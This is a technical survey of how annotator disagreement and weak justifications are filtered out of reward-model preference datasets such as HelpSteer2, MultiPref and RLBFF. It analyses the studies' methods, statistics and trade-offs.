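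This evidence supports the filter, but it is limited. Each figure comes from one training set-up, with no repeated runs to show how much scores vary by chance. For each of the three rows, the researchers also tried three learning rates, with up to four saved versions of the model for each rate, and reported the version with the highest RewardBench score. Using the same procedure for every row is fair, but picking the highest score makes small differences hard to interpret. In another run they removed 42 prompts that overlapped with RewardBench, less than half a percent of the data, and the score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. They reasonably call that "not very different", and the gap between the last two rows of the table is the same size.

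It is also unclear which samples were added back in the unfiltered runs. The text describes them as the 10% with a wide spread, but the results table refers to their spread in *helpfulness*, a different score from preference.

No run tests step 4, which removed twice as many tasks. The researchers could have kept these 2,000 pairs as ties, or trained on the individual votes, so that [-1, -1, 1] would count as two votes for one answer and one for the other.

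In 2025 Wang and colleagues called RewardBench no longer relevant for recent top models, since the best reward models scored above 95% on it. They also pointed out that the correct answers to its mathematics problems had a different format from the wrong ones, which could give them away. For some of the Chat-Hard prompts, GPT-4 had decided which answer was better, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's judgments.

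### Using strength as a weight

Strength of preference doesn't affect which pairs pass the filter, but it proved useful in training. Wang and colleagues introduced a variant called Scaled Bradley-Terry, which multiplies the usual loss by the overall strength m, from 1 to 3:

loss = −m log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

A pair rated "much better" counts three times as much in training as one rated "slightly better". With the same training pairs, this weighting raised the RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7.

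An older variant also uses m but subtracts it inside the logistic function, as σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m). The reward model then has to score the chosen answer more than m points above the rejected one to get a low loss. If annotators call an answer much better and the reward model puts it one point ahead, the older loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. The older variant scored 91.5, no better than ignoring preference strength.

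Scaled Bradley-Terry keeps close comparisons but gives them less weight. Slight preferences make up about 43% of the 7,118 pairs but at most 27% of the total weight. The researchers expect annotators to make more mistakes on close pairs, so the lower weight should also limit the damage from label noise. The method's gain of 1.2 points is about as large as the spread rule's, and it discards no pairs. Each gain was measured in a single set-up, so the results don't show which method is better.

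With the scaled loss, keeping the 2,000 pairs that step 4 removes would have had the same effect as removing them. Their averaged label would be an overall preference of 0, so m would be 0 and the loss would be zero whatever the reward model predicted.

### A format rule for justifications

Wang and colleagues gave little guidance on how to write justifications, which averaged about four sentences. They discarded the 7.6% that lacked a preference statement, such as "@Response 1 is better", because people who want to train a model as a judge need a verdict that software can find. They considered having a language model rewrite the justifications, but decided the extra data wasn't worth the risk of invented content.

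This rule checks format and is a poor check on vagueness. "B is just better" would pass if written with the right labels, but "A never mentions the hot water, and B takes too long to get to the first step" would fail because it doesn't name a winner. The rejected justifications included specific remarks like this. Some gave the strengths and weaknesses of each answer without comparing them, and others compared a single aspect without saying which answer was better overall. Still others described the answers as equal, a judgment the screen had no option for, and the rule removed these too.

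Only about half of the preference statements that passed the filter contained the word "because". The researchers describe the other half as giving a preference without explaining it.

Discarding a justification did not remove the annotator's vote. Another 500 or so of the 7,118 pairs have no representative justification, because it had to come from an annotator whose own score matched the overall preference, and sometimes no annotator's score did. For example, scores of [1, 1, 3] average 1.67, which rounds to 2, a score none of the three annotators chose.

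Wang and colleagues then tested whether a model learns more from reasons than from labels. They trained models, which they call Pairwise Justifiers, to read both answers, write a justification in the annotators' style and then give a verdict. These models scored 88.1 on RewardBench. The same kind of model scored 90.0 when trained to give only the verdict, and the base model scored 84.0 without either kind of training.

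The models that wrote justifications still did better on Chat-Hard (82.2 against 80.0), the category the researchers consider closest to what their annotators judged. They fell furthest behind on Reasoning (84.9 against 90.9), and NVIDIA's annotators had not judged any coding tasks. Using up to three justifications per task instead of one raised the overall score from 86.1 to 88.1.

Wang and colleagues suspect that a model can work out why an answer is better more effectively on its own than from people's explanations. They add that more structured justifications might lead to a different conclusion, and they later got better results from models rewarded for writing critiques whose scores matched people's. The experiment tests only whether a model should imitate people's justifications, and no run selected pairs by how good their justifications were. A justification that is poor text to imitate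 can still help a developer decide whether to trust the label next to it.

### What changed in HelpSteer3-Preference

The 2025 dataset has 40,476 pairs from more than 6,400 annotators and adds science, code and 13 languages other than English. Wang and colleagues kept the closest-three rule, the spread limit of two and the forced choice. They explain a wide spread as a sign that the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important, and the spread limit removes pairs with either problem.

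HelpSteer2-Preference changes the guideline so that overall helpfulness comes first and largely sets the strength of preference. A gap of up to one point in helpfulness means "slightly better", one to two points "better", and two or more "much better". The ranges overlap, so two people with identical ratings can still report different strengths. The guideline still breaks ties in favour of the shorter answer.

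Annotators now wrote justifications of just one or two sentences, with a fixed opening that named the winner, so they supplied the preference statement from the start. They also had to "avoid vague statements", but this rule applied only during writing, and the filter that followed used only the scores. The average justification fell from 483 characters to 215, and the share with a word related to correctness fell from 68% to 49%, which the researchers attribute to the shorter length.

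A single vote that "neither response is valid" now removes the whole task, even if four other annotators preferred one of the responses. This probably removes some of the hardest prompts, on which both models did badly. Annotators also had to flag and skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the dataset has no preferences about those, even where annotators might have agreed.

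Wang and colleagues still leave pairs with a preference of 0 out of training, but they now include them in the public release for other researchers to study. In the English and code data, preferences cluster around "better" for one answer or the other. In the multilingual data, which came from a different vendor, they cluster around 0, so the same rule probably removes a larger share of those pairs. The researchers suggest that the English and code vendor may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the answers closer in quality. If the training is the cause, the filter partly selects for how a vendor taught its annotators to rate.

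The multilingual data also has the lowest kappa, at 0.857 compared with 0.896 for general prompts, but its annotators may have disagreed no more than the others. Multilingual preferences vary less, which by itself lowers kappa, and the average squared difference between two annotators, estimated roughly from the published standard deviations, is 0.83 for multilingual tasks and 0.87 for general ones. The headline comparison with the older dataset, 0.890 against 0.878, is also doubtful, because Wang and colleagues list the 0.878 beside the 9,125 pairs that include zeros but reported 0.843 for those pairs in 2024.

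The main experiments vary which subjects go into training but not the filter, so they don't test the spread rule again. They do allow a loose comparison of the two datasets. On RM-Bench, a harder test built around subtle errors and differences in style, a model trained on the older data scored 77.3. The same base model trained on the new general subset, which has about twice as many pairs and uses the revised guideline, scored 77.1. On JudgeBench, the model trained on the new subset scored 69.7 and the other 68.6. The prompts and answers also differ between the datasets, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the guideline, but there is no sign of a large gain from it.

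## What agreement filters remove: an audit and a training experiment

The public release of HelpSteer2 left out the samples on which annotators differed most. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the individual annotations, including those for the excluded samples, to find out why people had disagreed. Several of HelpSteer2's makers took part. The researchers did the same for MultiPref, another public dataset, with about 10,000 preference pairs. People made all the judgments in both datasets.

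### Which pairs count as disputed

In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of answers. Each annotator could rate one answer slightly or significantly better than the other, or call a tie. For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues subtracted each annotator's helpfulness rating of one answer from their rating of the other. They treated a difference of one point as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

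They then applied the same rule to both datasets, counting a pair as having "diverging preferences" if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. This covers 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of the roughly 12,000 HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions.

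These pairs differ from the ones that the HelpSteer2-Preference filter removes. NVIDIA's filter uses direct comparisons instead of ratings, and it defines disputes differently. It removes splits over a slight difference, which Zhang and colleagues ignore, and it can keep a pair they count as disputed, where two of five people strongly preferred the other answer. The audit is therefore good evidence about the kinds of dispute that agreement filters act on, but it doesn't show exactly which pairs NVIDIA's filter deleted.

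### Why annotators disagreed

The researchers drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 random disputed pairs in each dataset. Three of them then separately coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, and a pair could have several causes. Cohen's kappa, which here counted only identical sets of causes as agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. The coders agreed far more often than chance would explain but still differed on a fair number of pairs.

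| Cause of the dispute | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

Each column adds up to about 160%, because many disputes had more than one cause. The radiator pair would count under verbosity, since one answer is twice as long. In a real example from MultiPref, someone asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and gets one answer of 356 words and another of 53.

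A task is underspecified when its prompt has more than one reasonable reading. For example, one HelpSteer2 prompt says, "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). In one response, the model describes itself as a robust and scalable server. In the other, it shows a command prompt and waits for input. Both readings are reasonable, and even careful annotators could not determine which one the user meant.

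Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Their evidence makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because their list of causes has no category for annotator carelessness. The "errors" category covers errors in the answers, which one annotator may miss or take more seriously than another. If someone clicks the wrong button on a pair whose answers differ in length, a coder could easily attribute the disagreement to verbosity. The coding shows that most disputed pairs contain something people could reasonably disagree about. To find out how often people really did disagree about it, a developer would have to show the same pairs to the same annotators again, as the retinal study did with its doctors.

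The sample is also small. With 50 to 100 coded pairs, a share such as 24% has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 12 points.

Even so, the table gives reasons to worry about coverage. A filter that deleted every disputed pair in MultiPref would remove many comparisons between different ways of refusing a request, which are hard to replace with easy pairs. It would also remove any pair in which one annotator spots a false claim that two others miss. Deleting such a pair keeps the wrong majority label out of training, but it also removes an example of a convincing mistake. Rechecking the claim could settle the dispute and keep the pair in the data.

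### How decisively reward models score disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues next tested how standard reward models handle disputes. They trained models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then used 500 held-out pairs from each dataset to measure how strongly each model favored the answer it ranked higher, whether or not people had agreed with that ranking.

One of the models was trained to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings from a single combined rating per answer. On pairs where people agreed on a winner, it scored one answer 1.57 points higher than the other on average. The gap was 0.86 on pairs that most people called a tie and 1.22 on disputed pairs, about halfway between the two. On pairs with significant preferences on both sides, it was 1.34, so the gap was closer to the one for agreed pairs when people were more sharply divided.

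Zhang and colleagues also trained Bradley-Terry models on every individual vote, including the minority votes that a combined label hides. Including these votes limits the gap, but it didn't help the models recognize disputes in new pairs. Instead, it made them less confident in general, even when nobody disagreed. On MultiPref, the average probability given to the favored answer fell from 0.79 to 0.67 when people agreed, and from 0.66 to 0.58 when they called a tie.

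The case for keeping minority votes is limited because a reward model also has to score answers nobody has judged. Minority votes keep the score gap small between answers that people compared. But a model that gives each answer a single score can't predict whether people will be divided over two new answers or indifferent between them.

Language models acting as judges have the same problem. With a widely used judging prompt, a model picked a winner in 73.8% of disputed MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. When people disagreed about whether an answer that complied with a harmful-sounding request was better than one that refused, the model chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer who used such a judge to settle disputed pairs would get labels that consistently leaned one way, even though the annotators did not share that leaning.

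### Predicting disagreement as well as quality

A distributional reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. Zhang and colleagues built two kinds.

The first, which they call a Mean-Var model, predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. The difference between two answers' scores then follows a normal curve with

mean = μ_A − μ_B

standard deviation = √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B).

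The correlation ρ accounts for people's tendency to judge similar answers alike. During training, the researchers set it from the share of annotators who called a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations so that the predicted share of each label matches the annotators' votes.

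Suppose two answers have the same mean. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of annotators will call a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If it is 2, the model predicts 20% ties and 23% significant preferences in each direction. An ordinary reward model would give a gap of zero in both cases.

The second kind predicts the share of annotators who will give an answer each of the five ratings. To measure how divisive an answer is, the researchers multiply the predicted share of lowest ratings by the predicted share of highest ratings. The result is 0.25 if half of the annotators give the lowest rating and half the highest, but 0 if everyone chooses the middle rating, although the average rating is the same in both cases.

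The researchers used AUROC to measure how well each model separated sharply disputed pairs from agreed ones. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random disputed pair as more disputed than a random agreed pair. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. For ordinary reward models, the researchers treated a small gap between a pair's two scores as a sign of dispute. Accuracy in the table is the share of individual annotators' choices that the model predicted correctly.

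| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean-Var | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The headline gain of 0.16 matches a comparison between the best distributional model on each dataset and a Bradley-Terry model. Mean-Var's gain on HelpSteer2 is smaller, at about 0.09. Mean-Var doesn't reduce accuracy, so a developer who can collect several votes per pair gives up little by using it. But with an AUROC of 0.65, the model ranks a disputed and an agreed pair the wrong way round about a third of the time, which is too often to rely on it when deciding what to do with individual pairs.

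An earlier version of the mean-and-spread method, which ignored ties and the strength of preferences, did worse on both measures, with an accuracy of 53.3% and an AUROC of 0.549 on MultiPref. That version also treated the two answers' scores as independent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tie and strength labels. The result still suggests that developers should keep the full scale and the tie button, even if they intend to train only on chosen and rejected answers.

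*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares models that predict a mean and a standard deviation with Bradley-Terry models trained on vote shares or majority labels, using datasets including HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could use a distributional model to find disputed pairs and remove them or treat them differently. They didn't train a language model this way, but they used the predicted-ratings model to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. Of the 50 prompts it ranked highest, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and 8 were underspecified. When a response to one of the underspecified prompts asked for clarification, WildBench's judge marked it as the loser in five of six cases. Removing such prompts from a benchmark stops it from penalizing a reasonable policy, but if a developer removed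 the same kinds of prompts from training data, the reward model would lose much of its guidance on when to refuse and when to ask.

### Five ways to treat disagreement

Training language models with and without disagreement is a more direct test of whether it is useful. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through the research platform Prolific. Each person rated five answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. The 1,761 answers came from a language model without safety training, and all the prompts concerned gender. On average, three people rated each answer.

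The researchers turned the toxicity ratings into preference pairs and used them to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, by DPO. They repeated the training with five ways of handling disagreement, then had GPT-4o-mini score the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table gives the average change in score from before DPO, pooled across the seven models.

| Treatment | Labels for each answer | Change in toxicity |
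|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | Every rater's | −0.242 |
| Average | The mean, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | The most common rating, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| Random selection | One rater's | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | The shared rating, if all raters gave the same one | −0.039 |

Keeping all ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did and about six times as much as full consensus did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that filtering it out weakens training.

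The full-consensus result can't support this on its own, because the training sets differed in size. The researchers acknowledge that full consensus "results in fewer examples", though they don't give the number for each treatment. Raters differed on about 85% of answers, so full consensus can have kept only about 260 of the 1,761, while keeping all ratings preserved nearly 5,500 toxicity ratings. A model trained on the smaller set would probably change less, whatever the ratings were.

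The researchers could have separated the effect of content from that of quantity by training on a random sample of the full data, as large as the consensus set. If toxicity had fallen by about 0.04, the amount of data would explain the poor result. If it had fallen by 0.2, the removed ratings must have contained something that the agreed ones lacked. Without this comparison, nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to content and how much to quantity.

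The comparison between averages and majority votes is more informative. Both give each answer one label, so they start from the same number of labeled answers, yet averaging reduced toxicity by 0.07 more. If two people strongly disagree that an answer is toxic and a third strongly agrees, the majority label records no toxicity, while the average moves one point toward the third person's view. The result supports the researchers' conclusion that minority ratings are useful, but it isn't conclusive. Answers with equal labels can't form a preference pair, so even these two training sets may have differed in size.

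Averages also did nearly as well as the full set of ratings, with about a third as many labels, which suggests that the number of labels isn't all that matters.

The result is compatible with NVIDIA's finding that its spread rule improved the reward model. Full consensus treats "disagree" and "strongly disagree" as a conflict, whereas NVIDIA's filter accepts any three scores on the same side. Full consensus also removed a far larger share of the data. In addition, NVIDIA tested the accuracy of a reward model, while Ali and colleagues measured how toxic a language model's answers were.

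The toxicity scores came from a single model, GPT-4o-mini. Two human experts checked 50 of the answers and agreed with its scores for toxicity and emotional awareness 85% of the time on average. But a lower toxicity score doesn't show that the trained models served the people in the minority any better.

### Who is outvoted

Ali and colleagues found that ratings differ systematically between demographic groups, so discarding minority votes can disadvantage particular groups. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's, and Black participants' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% higher than White participants'. These differences carried over into training. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on an equal number of men's.

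Black participants made up 12.6% of the sample, so a randomly chosen panel of three raters would have a Black majority about 4% of the time and at least one Black rater 33% of the time. If a Black rater disagrees with the other two, majority vote overrules that rater, while a strict agreement filter deletes the item. Under the filter, minority raters can therefore get items deleted but can't change the labels of those that remain. This picture is simplified, because people in the same group often disagree too. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was only 0.44 among Black raters and 0.35 among White raters.

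*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) looked for the same problem in HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 social media posts. Three people labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. These are labels for single posts, not preferences between answers, but the annotators also highlighted the words that justified their choice, information that most preference data lacks.

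Annotators disagreed on almost half of the posts. In 42.6% of the disputes in the test set, all three annotators thought the post was harmful and differed only over whether it was hateful or merely offensive. Muhumuza and colleagues used the highlighted words to test whether carelessness caused the disagreements. For each pair of annotators, they divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number either had highlighted. On these posts, this overlap averaged 0.59 for pairs who had chosen different labels and 0.57 for pairs who had chosen the same label. Some annotators highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed on the label.

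This is better evidence of a real difference of opinion than votes alone. If people had disagreed because one of them missed the offensive part, they would probably have highlighted different words. Instead, they seem to have noticed the same words and judged them by different standards. A developer could apply the same test to justifications, keeping a split vote when both sides refer to the same feature of an answer and asking for another look when they don't.

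The researchers then trained three classifiers on the posts. One used majority labels, one used the share of votes for each label, and one learned each annotator's labels separately and averaged the predictions. The first two were about 80% accurate on agreed posts and 58% on disputed ones. The third was 83% accurate on agreed posts and 55% on disputed ones. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when one different vote could change the correct answer.

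The more worrying result is that the majority-label classifier was more confident in its mistakes. When it misclassified a post that was either hateful or offensive, it gave its wrong answer an average probability of 0.71, compared with 0.50 for the classifier that learned from individual annotators. Keeping individual votes did not make the classifier more accurate.

Muhumuza and colleagues can't show whose values were outvoted, despite their paper's title, because HateXplain doesn't record the annotators' backgrounds. They also accept that with three people per post, a two-to-one split may come from one person misreading the post.

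In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 people in Malaysia rated three model-written answers to each prompt and could mark any number of them as acceptable. The paper gives the example of the year of Malaysia's independence. An answer of 1957 refers to the Federation of Malaya, and one of 1963 refers to the formation of Malaysia with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. If raters had to choose one, the other would be recorded as the worse answer, although the same person might accept both.

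Each of 107 prompts went to three participants. On 85 of them (79%), at least two answers had majority support. If the researchers had kept only one winner per prompt, answers in one of the three positions would have won on only 14 prompts, even though they had majority support on 73.

The 79% is about what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The figure therefore reflects how readily participants accepted answers and isn't evidence that they recognized the same answers as valid. Their written reasons are better evidence. For a question about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted an answer based on corporate practice. Two also accepted an answer that discussed the tension between national identity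 and workplace norms, because it explained both sides.

Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, and their sample was too small to compare ethnic groups or regions. An ordinary preference label also doesn't mean that the losing answer is unacceptable. Their study is most useful as a warning that a split vote may not be a real disagreement. Two people who choose different answers may each be happy with either one, and an agreement filter would then discard a pair of good answers.

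### What the filter gets right

Some disagreement is error, and a developer who keeps all of it trains on the errors too. To separate error from genuine disagreement, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes testing whether each annotator is consistent and whether an item's labels change with the wording of the question. The developer can then exclude or down-weight unreliable annotators and items, and treat the remaining disagreement as genuine. This takes more work than counting votes, because annotators have to judge some items more than once, but it targets label noise without penalizing consistent annotators for holding unusual views.

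*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) keeps disagreements about how good or bad an answer is, such as when one annotator calls the losing answer "normal" and another calls it "bad". It filters out labels that contradict the recorded winner, which it treats as logical errors. This is reasonable for cleaning data when the winner is already known. As a general rule, it would treat every disputed comparison as containing an error, including the radiator comparison, where both judgments were well argued.

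The strongest argument for filtering is that an ordinary reward model can't represent two camps, even if the developer keeps every vote. Suppose 60% of people want short answers and 40% want detailed ones. A Bradley-Terry model trained on all the votes scores short answers higher by log(60/40), or about 0.41 points. That gap accurately reflects the split, but the next stage of training exaggerates it. In DPO, a gap of g multiplies the odds of producing the preferred answer by e^(g/β). At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.41 multiplies them by about 58. A model that started out writing short and detailed answers equally often would end up writing short ones 98% of the time.

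The 40% therefore gain almost nothing from having their votes counted. They might even be better off if the developer deleted the disputed pairs, because those pairs push the model toward short answers. Majority vote is worse for them than keeping or deleting the pairs, because it records a 60–40 split as unanimous. So the choice between keeping and deleting disputed pairs matters less than it seems, unless the developer also changes what the reward model can represent or how the language model uses its scores.

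In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a system for improving chatbots in commercial use, filtering for agreement was much more valuable in the test set than in the training data. Three annotators labeled each item, and the paper compared reward models trained on unanimous items only, on all the votes, or on one random vote per item. The models trained on single votes, conflicts included, still did well on a test set of unanimous items. On a test set with one random vote per item, trained models scored almost the same as untrained ones, because the labels were too noisy to show the improvement.

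Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend that general evaluations use only pairs on which people agree. But such a test can't measure the damage from filtering disputed pairs out of the training data, because it excludes those pairs too. To measure that, a developer needs a second test set of disputed pairs, with every vote preserved, to check whether the reward model's predictions match how people were divided.

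## Rejecting vague criteria and weak justifications

An agreement filter passes a comment like "B is just better" whenever the votes match, so a developer has to check the wording of comments to catch vague feedback.

### Checking the criterion before the vote

One thing to check is the criterion annotators use to judge answers. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a test for reward models that covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Each item contains a prompt, two answers from AI models, a written criterion, and a label showing which answer is better by that criterion or that they tie. Annotators wrote several criteria for each prompt, and three people then labeled every item independently.

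A clear criterion can settle a dispute that extra votes wouldn't. Both camps in the radiator dispute can agree on B if the criterion is "warns the reader about any danger", or on A if it is "gets to the first step quickly". "Is a good answer" is too vague to settle the dispute. A criterion can also be too narrow. "Tells the tenant to turn the heating off first" describes B, so anyone can find the right label by matching words, and the item hardly tests judgment.

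Jin and colleagues discarded 23% of items for "invalid" criteria and then 15% for conflicting preferences. They don't define "invalid" alongside these figures, and it could include irrelevant criteria as well as vague or narrow ones, so the share rejected for vagueness may be well below 23%. The finished test has 3,725 items, which implies a starting total of 5,700 to 6,000, depending on whether the 15% refers to the remaining items or to all of them. Either way, the check on criteria removed more items than the check on agreement. Because it came first, it probably also removed some items that the second check would have discarded.

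Three computer science doctoral students who co-wrote the paper did all the annotation, so the people who wrote the criteria also applied them. Colleagues who share a field and guidelines may agree on what "professional tone" means when strangers would not, so a criterion that passed this check could still be vague to an ordinary user.

The test contains only criteria that passed and items on which the annotators didn't conflict, so it can't measure how well a reward model handles a vague request such as "make it look nicer". Even these filtered items were hard for the models of the time. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose correctly between the first answer, the second answer and a tie 66.5% of the time.

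For training, Jin and colleagues instead had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the criteria for 69,000 preference pairs, and three smaller models checked that each label followed from its criterion. This tests only consistency, so a vague criterion could pass. When the researchers left these pairs out of training, their reward model's score fell from 65.4% to 58.7% overall and from 75.3% to 54.9% on text answers, but it hardly changed on generated images. The drop shows that a reward model has to be trained on written criteria before it can follow them. It is weaker evidence of the criteria's general value, because the test measures that same skill and the smaller training set had a fifth fewer pairs.

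### Removing the annotator instead of the item

Many votes come without a written reason. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's public Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The paper reports that 44% of annotations include a "high-quality" explanation of the choice. A check on individual explanations could not assess the other 56%.

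A developer can get around this by judging annotators instead of individual items. An auditor reads a sample of each annotator's explanations, and the developer removes everything from annotators whose explanations are often weak. This also removes their careless votes that had no explanation, but it discards all their good judgments too.

In an invented example, the auditor reads ten explanations per annotator and the developer removes anyone with four or more weak ones. The chance of removal depends on how often the auditor would call that person's explanations weak:

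| Share of explanations the auditor calls weak | Chance of removal |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12% |
| 30% | 35% |
| 50% | 83% |

The rule removes most people in the last row, although half of their explanations were fine. The first two rows are more troubling, because removing people turns a modest difference in writing style into a large difference in who is represented. Suppose the 20% group writes in its first language and the 30% group in its second, and both take equal care. If each group starts with 100 annotators, about 88 remain in the first group and 65 in the second. Rejecting weak explanations one at a time would have kept 80% of the first group's explanations and 70% of the second's.

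A larger sample lowers the chance of removal for both groups, but the second group still loses far more people. If the auditor reads 40 explanations and the developer keeps the same 40% limit, the chance falls below 1% for the first group and to about 12% for the second.

Such losses would matter a great deal in a dataset like Community Alignment, which has samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in all five countries. A developer who removes annotators would need to count the removals by group and recruit replacements to keep that balance.

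The explanations of people with unusual preferences may also look weak, however careful those people are, because none of the replies they can choose from suits them. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. Annotators can choose only from the replies on the screen, which tend to be alike. When the researchers sampled four replies independently from a model, at least one expressed traditional values 15% of the time on average. When they prompted a model to write four replies together that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

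An annotator who wants a religious reply but sees four secular ones still has to pick one. The vote records a preference among secular replies, so the explanation is the only place where the annotator can say that a religious reply was missing. An auditor who expects each explanation to support the chosen answer could easily mark that explanation as weak, although it may be the most informative thing the annotator wrote.

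### Turning comments into yes-or-no principles

NVIDIA's HelpSteer team took another approach, using a model to pick out the specific points in every comment. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started from a dataset of 40,821 prompts with two answers each. People commented on one answer at a time, and up to three people wrote 2 to 10 sentences about each answer.

The researchers wanted to turn these comments into "principles", meaning qualities that an answer either has or lacks. In their example, an annotator praises code for following the user's requirements but wishes it had comments next to the changed line. The feedback becomes two principles, "follows the user's requirements: yes" and "includes inline comments: no".

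The language model DeepSeek-V3 extracted the principles. For each one, it had to quote the supporting part of the comment and then mark the principle as fulfilled, not fulfilled or partially fulfilled. The researchers required quotes because, without them, the model often invented principles. They started with about 1.2 million principles and removed most of them in four steps.

| What the researchers removed | Share removed |
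|---|---|
| Principles whose quotation didn't plausibly come from the comment | 2.2% |
| Every principle called "helpfulness" | 4.5% |
| Principles marked "partially" | 13.8% |
| Principles that the other annotators had not also raised | about 90% of the rest (calculated) |

In the first step, a program compared the quotation with the comment and gave the match a score out of 100. Anything above 60 passed, so the model could paraphrase slightly. This score could not show whether the quotation supported the principle.

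The second step comes closest to a rule against vagueness, because "helpfulness" is only an overall verdict. The term was also common simply because every comment began with a set phrase about how helpful the response was.

The third step removes hedged judgments. Wang and colleagues prefer a clear yes or no, because "partially" could mean 10% or 90% and annotators mean different things by words like "slightly". But an answer that explains four steps well and garbles the fifth is partly clear, and the finished data cannot record that.

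The last step, an agreement filter, does nearly all of the filtering. Annotators use different words for the same quality, such as "correctness" and "accuracy of information", so the researchers used another model to turn each principle into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. They kept a principle only if every other annotator had raised a principle whose similarity to it was above 0.8. As they describe it, the rule compares the names of the principles, and they don't say whether the yes-or-no answers also had to match.

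This step favors general remarks over specific ones because it keeps a point only if all three annotators mention it. Suppose each annotator has the same independent chance of mentioning a given point. If that chance is 90%, 81% of one annotator's mentions survive, but if it is 30%, only 9% do. Nearly everyone comments on clarity. Far fewer people notice that an answer about a radiator leaves out the hot water, and if only one annotator does, the filter deletes the remark. The surviving principles fit this pattern. The original comments are detailed, but more than half of the principles are a single word, and the most common words are "clarity", "accuracy" and "relevance".

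About 100,000 principles remained across the three annotators, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning. Wang and colleagues report an average of 1.27 principles per piece of feedback. This average must exclude comments that lost all their principles, because 100,000 principles across up to 245,000 comments is only about 0.4 per comment. At 1.27 per answer, the 33,000 merged principles cover roughly 26,000 of the 81,642 answers, so about two thirds of the answers seem to have dropped out of the training data.

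The researchers chose this trade-off deliberately. They call the filter "high-precision and low-recall", meaning that most of the principles it keeps should be correct, even if it discards many other correct ones. They argue that they had plenty to start with, and that strict filtering protects the reward model from learning mis-specified criteria. That argument is sensible about quantity but doesn't address coverage, because the correct principles lost are mainly those that only one careful reader noticed.

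Three volunteers then checked 126 random principles against the original comments. Their majority verdict agreed with the extracted principle and its yes-or-no answer in 88.9% of cases, though with a sample this small, the true figure could be from about 83% to 94%. Each volunteer spent less than an hour, or under half a minute per item. Agreement among the volunteers was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for three or more people) of 0.447, which may be low partly because most items got the same verdict. The check shows that the model usually summarized the comments faithfully, but it did not test whether the comments were right or the principles were specific.

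### What the principles did for the reward model

Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model to read a prompt, an answer and a principle, and to predict "Yes" or "No". The reward is

reward = log P(Yes) − log P(No).

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.1, the reward is 2.2. If both are equally likely, the reward is 0. This model can give the same answer a high score for accuracy and a low one for brevity, which an ordinary reward model can't do.

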